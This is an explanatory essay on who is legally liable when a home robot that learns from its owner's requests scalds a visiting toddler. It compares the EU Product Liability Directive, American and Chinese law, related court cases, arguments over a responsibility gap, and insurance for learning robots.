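Suppose the tea robot scalds the visiting toddler. The toddler's family could seek compensation from the maker, the owner or somebody else who changed the robot. What they have to prove depends on the kind of claim:

- Strict liability for defects. A maker pays for harm caused by a defective product, even if it took every reasonable precaution. The family has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not carelessness.
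- Negligence. A person pays if they failed to take reasonable care and somebody got hurt as a result. This is the usual claim against a private owner.
- Contract. A buyer can hold a seller to what the seller promised. The toddler's family bought nothing, so a contract will rarely help them.

### The EU's new liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes companies strictly liable for defective products, including software. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products first supplied in the EU on or after 9 December 2026.

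The original text covered products supplied after 9 December, while the 1985 directive continued to apply only to those supplied before that date, so a robot supplied that day would have fallen under neither. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap, but the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products* (2024), gives the old date.

Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. The number of the 27 that have done so is unconfirmed. In a state that misses the deadline, the family generally could not rely on the directive itself against a private company. They would have to use existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the national law's wording allows. They might also be able to claim compensation from the state for losses caused by the delay.

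### When learned behavior is a defect

Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In assessing this, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold.

The recitals in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), as adopted, state that a maker that gives a product the ability to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable if that behavior causes harm, because people can legitimately expect the maker to design software that prevents hazardous behavior. Recitals guide courts but do not bind them as the articles do.

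A robot must be as safe as the public at large may expect, so an owner's satisfaction with one that serves tea quickly doesn't lower the level of safety owed to a toddler. The maker must also allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration and the ordinary behavior of children.

A robot is not defective merely because it can learn or because a competitor makes a safer one. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property and private data. It does not cover breaches of privacy, so a guest whom the robot only filmed would have to claim under a different law.

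### The maker's control after the sale

Makers have traditionally had a defense if they could show that a product was probably safe when they sold it and became defective later. That defense seems to fit a robot that moved at 0.5 metres per second when sold and later learned to move at 1.0.

The directive largely rules it out for software within the manufacturer's control, and the recitals expressly include machine-learning algorithms. A maker keeps control of a product as long as it can send updates, either itself or through another company. It also controls any modifications it makes or authorizes. Most makers of learning robots will meet at least one of these conditions, because they send updates and offer teaching as a feature.

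A maker might try to avoid this by selling a robot that learns entirely offline and that the maker cannot update, but the maker would still have authorized the learning. The family could also argue that the real defect was the lack of a safe limit on what the robot could learn, and that this defect existed when the robot was sold.

Another defense protects a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the maker itself knew. This standard applies for the whole time the maker controls the product, so a maker that keeps sending updates has to keep up with research.

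This defense looks weak for the tea robot. Bobu and colleagues showed in 2018 that a robot can learn the wrong lesson from an ordinary push, and the later work on rewards and self-improving agents is also public. A maker could perhaps use the defense for a new kind of failure, but not merely because it had never seen this robot hurry past this child. Member states may also exclude the defense under certain conditions.

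### Whether teaching makes the owner a manufacturer

A substantial modification is a change after sale that alters a product's risk enough for the law to treat it as a new product. The directive first looks to product safety law for the threshold. If that law has none, the change must meet two conditions:

1. It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
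2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of a hazard or increases the risk.

A change meets the Machinery Regulation's own threshold only if the maker did not foresee or plan it and it affects safety so much that the machine needs new protective measures.

Teaching a robot to serve tea faster increases the risk, but a maker that invites owners to ask for faster service has foreseen that change. Such teaching will therefore often not be a substantial modification. The term would fit better if a robot generalized from handing over tea to throwing objects across the room.

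According to the new directive's recitals, continuous learning can substantially modify a product. If it does, the law treats the robot as newly supplied at the moment of the change. The maker is normally liable for ten years after first supplying a product, and a substantial modification restarts that period. A robot sold in November 2026 might also come under the new directive if learning substantially modified it in 2028, although no court has had the chance to decide this.

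A private owner who teaches a robot does not become its manufacturer by doing so. A person who modifies a product takes on a manufacturer's liability only if the modification is substantial, happens outside the original maker's control, and the person then supplies the product or puts it to its first use in the course of a commercial activity. The tea robot's owner used a maker-authorized feature at home. Even selling the robot privately to a neighbor would not normally be a commercial activity.

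Businesses face a greater risk of liability. A rental company that installs its own learning software against the maker's wishes and then hires out the robot could legally become its manufacturer. It is less clear whether this would apply to a care home that makes the same change but keeps the robot for its own residents, because a court would have to decide whether using the modified robot counts as putting a new product into service. A business that only teaches the robot through the maker's normal menus faces much less risk.

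### Logs and the burden of proof

The toddler's family has to prove that the robot was defective, but most of the evidence is on the maker's servers or inside the robot. The directive therefore lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the family shows that its claim is plausible. The maker may have to compile existing data into a new document and present it in an understandable form. The court can protect trade secrets.

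For the tea robot, the family would want records of the handover speed, what the sensors detected, the active software version and the owner's past requests. The request history could help either side. Ten approved speed increases would show that the maker's software let a hazard grow, while a record that the owner had overridden a question about visiting children would shift attention to the owner's conduct.

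A court must presume that the robot was defective in any of three situations:

- The maker fails to disclose evidence when the court requires it.
- The robot violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. According to the recitals, that includes lacking a log that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the family only has to show that one was likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the family does not need to explain how the AI works. A similar rule applies to proving that the defect caused the injury. The maker may rebut all these presumptions, for instance with video showing that the robot had already stopped and the toddler pulled the mug out of its hand.

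However, the logs may no longer exist by the time a family sues. Families have three years to bring a claim, counted from when they knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and who was responsible, but the Machinery Regulation requires the safety data to remain available for only one year.

The owner may also hold evidence that the maker does not. The directive's disclosure rules cover the family and the company it is suing, but national law governs access to evidence held by anyone else. An owner who resets the robot after the accident, perhaps only out of fear, could erase the adapter needed to explain what happened.

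### The robot exceeds its own limit

Suppose the maker promises that the robot will never move a mug faster than 0.16 metres per second near another person. After months of ordinary requests, the robot hands over a mug of tea at 1.0 metre per second while a toddler stands beside it.

This is the family's easiest case against the maker. The family would have to prove the scald and show, from logs or video, that the robot exceeded its limit. A court would probably treat this as an obvious malfunction. If the Machinery Regulation applies to the robot, the failure would violate the regulation's rule that learning must not override safety limits. Since such a defect typically causes harm like a scald, the court would also presume that the defect caused this one.

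The family's case would be harder if the robot had obeyed its speed limit of 1.0 metre per second, but the maker had set that limit too high. The family could not then point to a malfunction. They would have to use safety standards and evidence of what other designs can do to argue that the public expects a home robot to slow down near a small child.

If the maker is outside the EU, the family can claim from its importer or authorized representative in the EU. This could matter for home humanoids, many of which come from American or Chinese companies.

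A negligence claim against the owner would probably fail, because the owner made requests that the robot was designed to accept and had no reason to expect it to exceed its own limit. The claim might succeed if the owner had seen the robot rush past the toddler earlier that morning and done nothing.

Some countries make claims against owners easier. In France, a person who has custody of a thing is generally liable for the harm it causes, even if they were not careless. French courts have sometimes separated custody of a thing's use from custody of its internal structure, which can remain with the maker. That distinction is hard to apply to a robot that learns, because using the robot changes its internal structure. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make negligence claims involving AI easier across the EU, but withdrew it in 2025.

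### The owner ignores a clear warning

Now suppose the robot did what its maker intended. Before the visit, the app displayed a message that fast handovers could scald a child, with a button to turn them off. The owner dismissed the message.

The owner now looks negligent. The family would have to show that the owner knew or should have known about the danger, could easily have avoided it, and caused the injury by failing to. A log of the dismissed message would be strong evidence.

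The maker may still be liable because, according to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The family would have to prove that a robot is too dangerous if a child's safety depends on a busy owner reading a message. Their case would be good if the robot could have detected the toddler and slowed down by itself. The maker could best answer that detection was too unreliable, so a specific and timely warning was the safest available option. The maker would still have to explain why the robot didn't serve tea slowly whenever it was unsure.

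If the robot was defective, the maker would have to compensate the toddler in full even if the owner was careless, because under the directive a third party's act or omission cannot reduce the maker's liability to the injured person. The maker could then try to recover part of the money from the owner under national law.

The result would be different if the owner had been scalded. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person, or anyone they are responsible for, was at fault. An owner whose seven-year-old had taught the robot to race could therefore receive less compensation for their own injuries.

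On a plain reading of the directive, a parent's failure to watch a toddler would not reduce the toddler's claim, because the toddler is not responsible for the parent. It could reduce a separate claim by the parent.

If the message had instead offered a safety update that the owner refused to install, the maker would generally not be liable for the lack of the update, because installing it was beyond the maker's control. The maker would still be liable for a defect that the robot had when it was sold.

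### The owner installs outside software

In this version, the robot reliably limited its speed to 0.16 metres per second near people. The owner found the robot too slow and installed another company's program, which removed the limit.

The maker now has a good defense, because the danger arose after the sale from software it did not supply or approve. Under the recitals, a maker does not consent to outside software merely by making it possible to install or failing to forbid it. The family would have to find a defect in the original robot. They might show that anyone could remove the limit with two taps, or that the maker knew thousands of owners were doing it and could have blocked the program with an update.

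The company that sold the program could be strictly liable as a manufacturer, since software is a product under the directive. The family would have to prove that the program was defective and caused the scald. A notice that users install the program at their own risk would not bind the toddler, because companies cannot use a contract to limit this liability toward an injured person.

The directive would not apply to volunteers who had written the program and given it away outside any commercial activity. It would apply if they had supplied the program in exchange for personal data and used that data for anything other than improving the program's security, compatibility or interoperability.

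The strongest claim is against the owner, who deliberately removed a protective limit and then let a toddler stand near the robot. Removing the limit is probably a substantial modification outside the maker's control, but the claim is still one of negligence because the owner did not supply or use the robot commercially and so does not become its manufacturer. The toddler's compensation may therefore depend on whether the owner has savings or insurance.

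### American law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU directive. Most product claims fall under state law, which varies. An injured toddler can usually sue as a bystander. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the Supreme Court of California reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers because, unlike buyers, they have no chance to inspect the product.

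In many states, a family claiming a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Courts often compare the cost of the alternative with the harm it would prevent. In the earlier recall example, 10,000 tea robots were expected to cause four scalds a year. If each scald causes $50,000 of harm, the expected harm over five years is $1 million. Adding a $30 limiter to every robot would cost $300,000, so the family would have a strong argument even if the limiter prevented only half of the scalds.

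Courts in other states also consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. This test helps the family if the robot did something unexpected, such as exceeding its own limit.

American courts usually judge a design as it was when the maker sold the product. No general rule treats later learning as part of the defect. The family would therefore argue that the maker sold a defective learning process that could turn harmless requests into a dangerous habit. They could also claim failure to warn if the maker never told owners that "faster" would also apply when guests visited.

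States differ on how much an ignored warning protects the robot's maker. Older authority lets a seller assume that people will read and follow an adequate warning. Under the more recent *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a warning does not replace a reasonably safe design.

Two New York decisions are closely relevant to the outside software. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine, and a worker's hand was injured. The state's highest court held that the maker was not liable for a design defect, because somebody else had substantially altered a machine that was safe when sold. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old lost a hand and part of his forearm in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. The same court held that a maker can still be liable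 for failing to warn about a foreseeable alteration. A robot maker that knows owners remove the robot's speed limit should therefore warn them, even if it did not design the program they use.

Neither decision fits ordinary teaching well. Cutting through a gate defeats the maker's design, whereas asking for faster tea uses it.

American families can also demand a wide range of documents before trial, so they could often get the logs without the special disclosure rules that the EU needed. Their compensation depends heavily on how their state's law divides the blame.

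### Chinese law

In China, the Civil Code lets a person injured by a defective product claim from either its producer or its seller. Whoever was operating the product may also be liable if at fault. In guidance issued in September 2026, the Supreme People's Court told lower courts to base liability in AI disputes on fault unless a law provides otherwise, and to consider how well the AI's user could foresee and control the harm.

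Physical AI products fall under product liability. The law professor Sun Haoliang writes in Legal Daily (2026) that courts deciding whether such a product is defective should weigh factors including its purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how far the user controls it. This resembles the EU's learning factor but places more weight on the user. A Chinese maker could argue that the tea robot's owner controlled the speed. The family could answer that the owner controlled the speed only when making the request, not when the robot decided to move the same way near a child.

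China's Product Quality Law has also long let a producer avoid liability by proving that the defect did not exist when it put the product into circulation. Chinese law has no equally explicit rule extending the maker's responsibility for software it still controls. Someone harmed by the robot that exceeded its own limit would have a promising product liability claim in China too. Whether the owner could have foreseen the danger would matter considerably in the case of the ignored warning, and even more in the case of the outside software.

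The guidance contains a rule for cars with driver assistance. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained in an interview with the state broadcaster CCTV (2026) that the driver, producer and seller each pay according to their share of responsibility, or equally if a court cannot separate the shares. The rule does not cover home robots, but a court could apply the same part of the Civil Code to an owner and a robot maker.

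Suppose the toddler's losses are 90,000 in local currency, and a court finds the owner two-thirds responsible and the maker one-third.

| Rule | Most the family can collect from the maker | Most the family can collect from the owner |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | 90,000 | Depends on national law |
| American state with joint and several liability | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| American state with several liability only | 30,000 | 60,000 |
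| Chinese court dividing liability by share | 30,000 | 60,000 |

The family can collect at most 90,000 in total. The choice of rule matters most if the owner has no money, because dividing liability by share would then leave the toddler without two-thirds of the compensation.

Evidence is also a problem in China. In the October 2026 People's Daily discussion of robot injuries, Zheng Fei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, said that victims have difficulty proving fault and causation because companies hold the operating logs and technical data. Under the new guidance, courts can collect evidence that a party cannot obtain. Sun adds that a court may accept the other side's claim if a party withholds electronic data without good reason. Zheng also suggests adjusting the burden of proof in highly technical cases.

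Accidents involving robots usually have no neutral investigator. The lawyer Luo Sikai told the business news outlet Yicai (September 2026) that traffic police issue an official finding after a car accident, but victims of robot accidents often have to go to court to establish what happened. In his view, the brand does not have to pay unless there is evidence of a quality defect. A family may never find that evidence unless someone independent reads the robot's logs.

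### Cases close to the tea accident

The People's Daily discussion describes a decided case with similar facts. In March 2024, a delivery robot knocked over a child under four who was running in a restaurant in Chaozhou, cutting the skin above the child's left eye. The family sued the restaurant for more than 10,000 yuan, arguing that it had no safety signs and too little protection. The restaurant replied that its staff had repeatedly told the mother to watch the child.

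The court held the restaurant liable for 50% of the loss. The restaurant had not proved that it met its duty to keep customers safe, and the child's guardian had failed to supervise properly. Xie Zefen, the judge in the case, later advised businesses to put up clear warnings, plan safer routes, inspect their robots and train their staff.

The case shows that a Chinese court may reduce a child's compensation because of a parent's carelessness, which the EU directive does not appear to allow in a claim against the maker. It is less useful for judging liability for what a robot has learned, because the dispute concerned the restaurant's safety duty and nothing in the account suggests that the restaurant had taught the robot to move dangerously. That duty applies to businesses and public places, not to private homes.

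Many other disputes end without a judgment, which leaves other courts no reasoning to follow. After a humanoid injured a boy who had crossed a safety line at a shopping mall in Linyi, the rental company paid all his medical and nutrition costs, according to Legal Daily (July 2026). A science museum in Xiangyang settled with the parents of an injured girl after more than nine months.

An American car case bears more directly on how a maker and a user share the blame. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot looked away to find a dropped phone and crashed into a parked vehicle, killing a woman who was standing beside it and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

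Both victims were bystanders, and the maker was still liable despite the user's obvious mistake. However, the driver had not taught the car its behavior. Neither the Chaozhou judgment nor the Tesla verdict shows how a court would treat a dangerous habit that a robot learned from its owner's harmless requests.

### The case for holding the maker responsible

The maker decides what the robot can learn, how much each request can change its behavior and whether any limits stay fixed. It can examine patterns across thousands of homes, which no owner can, and spread the cost of accidents across all its customers instead of leaving one family to bear it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. When the safeguard is a speed limit near children, the maker can nearly always provide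 it most cheaply.

Members of China's Supreme People's Court expressed a similar view while drafting the AI guidance. The court's newspaper reported in September 2026 that they wanted courts to restrain the profit motive of developers and providers and make them take more responsibility for safety.

The best argument against making the maker pay for all harm caused by owners' lessons is that it cannot see who is visiting. If it has to pay every time, it may collect more video from homes or stop offering personalization, which would hurt disabled owners who need a robot to adapt to them. It would also be unfair to charge careful customers for harm caused by an owner who deliberately removed a safety limit.

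The reply is convincing for the outside software but not for ordinary requests. The robot can slow down for visitors without identifying them or sending video anywhere. If it cannot set a safe limit for something, it can leave that out of what owners may teach.

### The case for holding the owner responsible

The owner asked for the speed, benefited from it and knew a child was coming. People who keep a dangerous dog or drive a car cannot usually blame the breeder or manufacturer for everything that happens. If owners never had to pay damages, they would have less reason to watch their robots, heed warnings or tell the robot to slow down.

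If an owner who lives alone asks a robot to serve tea faster, and the robot later hands over a cup just as quickly beside a toddler, the owner did not choose to have it move that fast near a child. The software extended the request to a new situation, and holding the owner responsible for that would be harsh unless the robot had shown them it would do so.

Yicai reported in November 2026 that the internet pioneer Nii Quaynor, speaking at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, warned against simply holding the person nearest the robot responsible, or letting responsibility get lost in a complex supply chain. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has described a similar pattern in aviation and other automated systems, where the nearest human, whom she calls a "moral crumple zone", takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled.

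An owner's responsibility should grow with what they knew and could control. It should be slight if they made an ordinary request, considerable if they had been specifically warned, and greatest if they had removed a limit on the robot.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning from experience can act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so it may be unfair to blame either. The machine cannot take responsibility in their place. Zheng likewise holds that a robot cannot independently bear legal liability.

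At Wuzhen, Zhu Haifeng of the testing company TÜV SÜD noted that a defect can also be difficult to trace because different companies supply a robot's hardware and AI. For example, one company might provide the language model that stored "likes quick service", another the policy and a third the child detector.

The argument is strongest for moral blame. Everyone involved in the tea accident might have acted reasonably on what they knew, and a court order to pay would not make any of them a bad person. But people can foresee a kind of accident without predicting the exact one. A maker that lets people teach a robot to move faster can foresee that it will sometimes move too fast near someone, and can set a speed limit without knowing how the robot will reach it.

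Strict liability also lets the family claim compensation without proving that anyone at the company should have foreseen the scald. This closes much of the gap for the toddler, but the EU directive still requires a defect. If the robot was as safe as the public could expect and the owner was careful, the family could have no one to claim from, at least in countries where the owner is liable only for negligence.

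A smaller gap in compensation arises if the responsible company has gone bankrupt, which is a realistic risk with young robotics companies. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims in these cases but does not require them to.

### Insurance for robots that learn

Insurance can pay the family even when the liable person has little money. Depending on its wording, an owner's home or personal liability policy may cover negligence involving a household robot. A maker can insure itself against product claims, though the EU directive does not require it to. An insurer might refuse to pay if the owner removed a safety limit.

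Insurers in China have begun to develop policies specifically for robots. In September 2025, CPIC launched a product for the commercial use of humanoids that covers both damage to the robot and harm to other people, according to the Russian news agency Prime (December 2026). Ping An included the price of a policy in robot leasing payments, and PICC insured two robots at a university. Prime adds that such cover is not yet universal even in China. Legal Daily's July article mentions a first insurance payout in the robot rental business.

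The market is still immature. An employee of one insurer told Yicai that her company negotiates most of these policies individually because it has no clear standard for assessing responsibility or damage. Rental companies are more willing than others to buy them, but the numbers are small. Luo adds that insurers have almost no past claims on which to base prices, that new models differ greatly from old ones, and that makers may not want to share their data.

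An insurer with too little accident data may greatly overestimate the cost of covering a robot. Suppose 10,000 robots cause four scalds a year, each doing $50,000 of harm. The expected cost is $20 per robot per year. An insurer that observed only 1,000 of these robots for a year would have about a 67% chance of seeing no scalds. If it saw none, it could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3 scalds per 1,000 robots a year. A cautious insurer might therefore assume a cost of up to $150 per robot per year, more than seven times the expected figure.

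Learning complicates insurance in two ways. Owners teach robots of the same model different habits, so the model's average accident rate last year may not predict the risk from a particular robot this year. Insurers also prefer accidents that happen independently, but a faulty fleet update could make thousands of insured robots dangerous on the same day.

Insurers could charge less for robots with fixed speed limits, or ask for logs that show how each robot has changed. A fixed limit is easier to verify, and the insurer learns nothing about the household from it. Detailed logs might allow insurers to set fairer prices, but they could also reveal how often a frail relative visits or when a child is in the kitchen.
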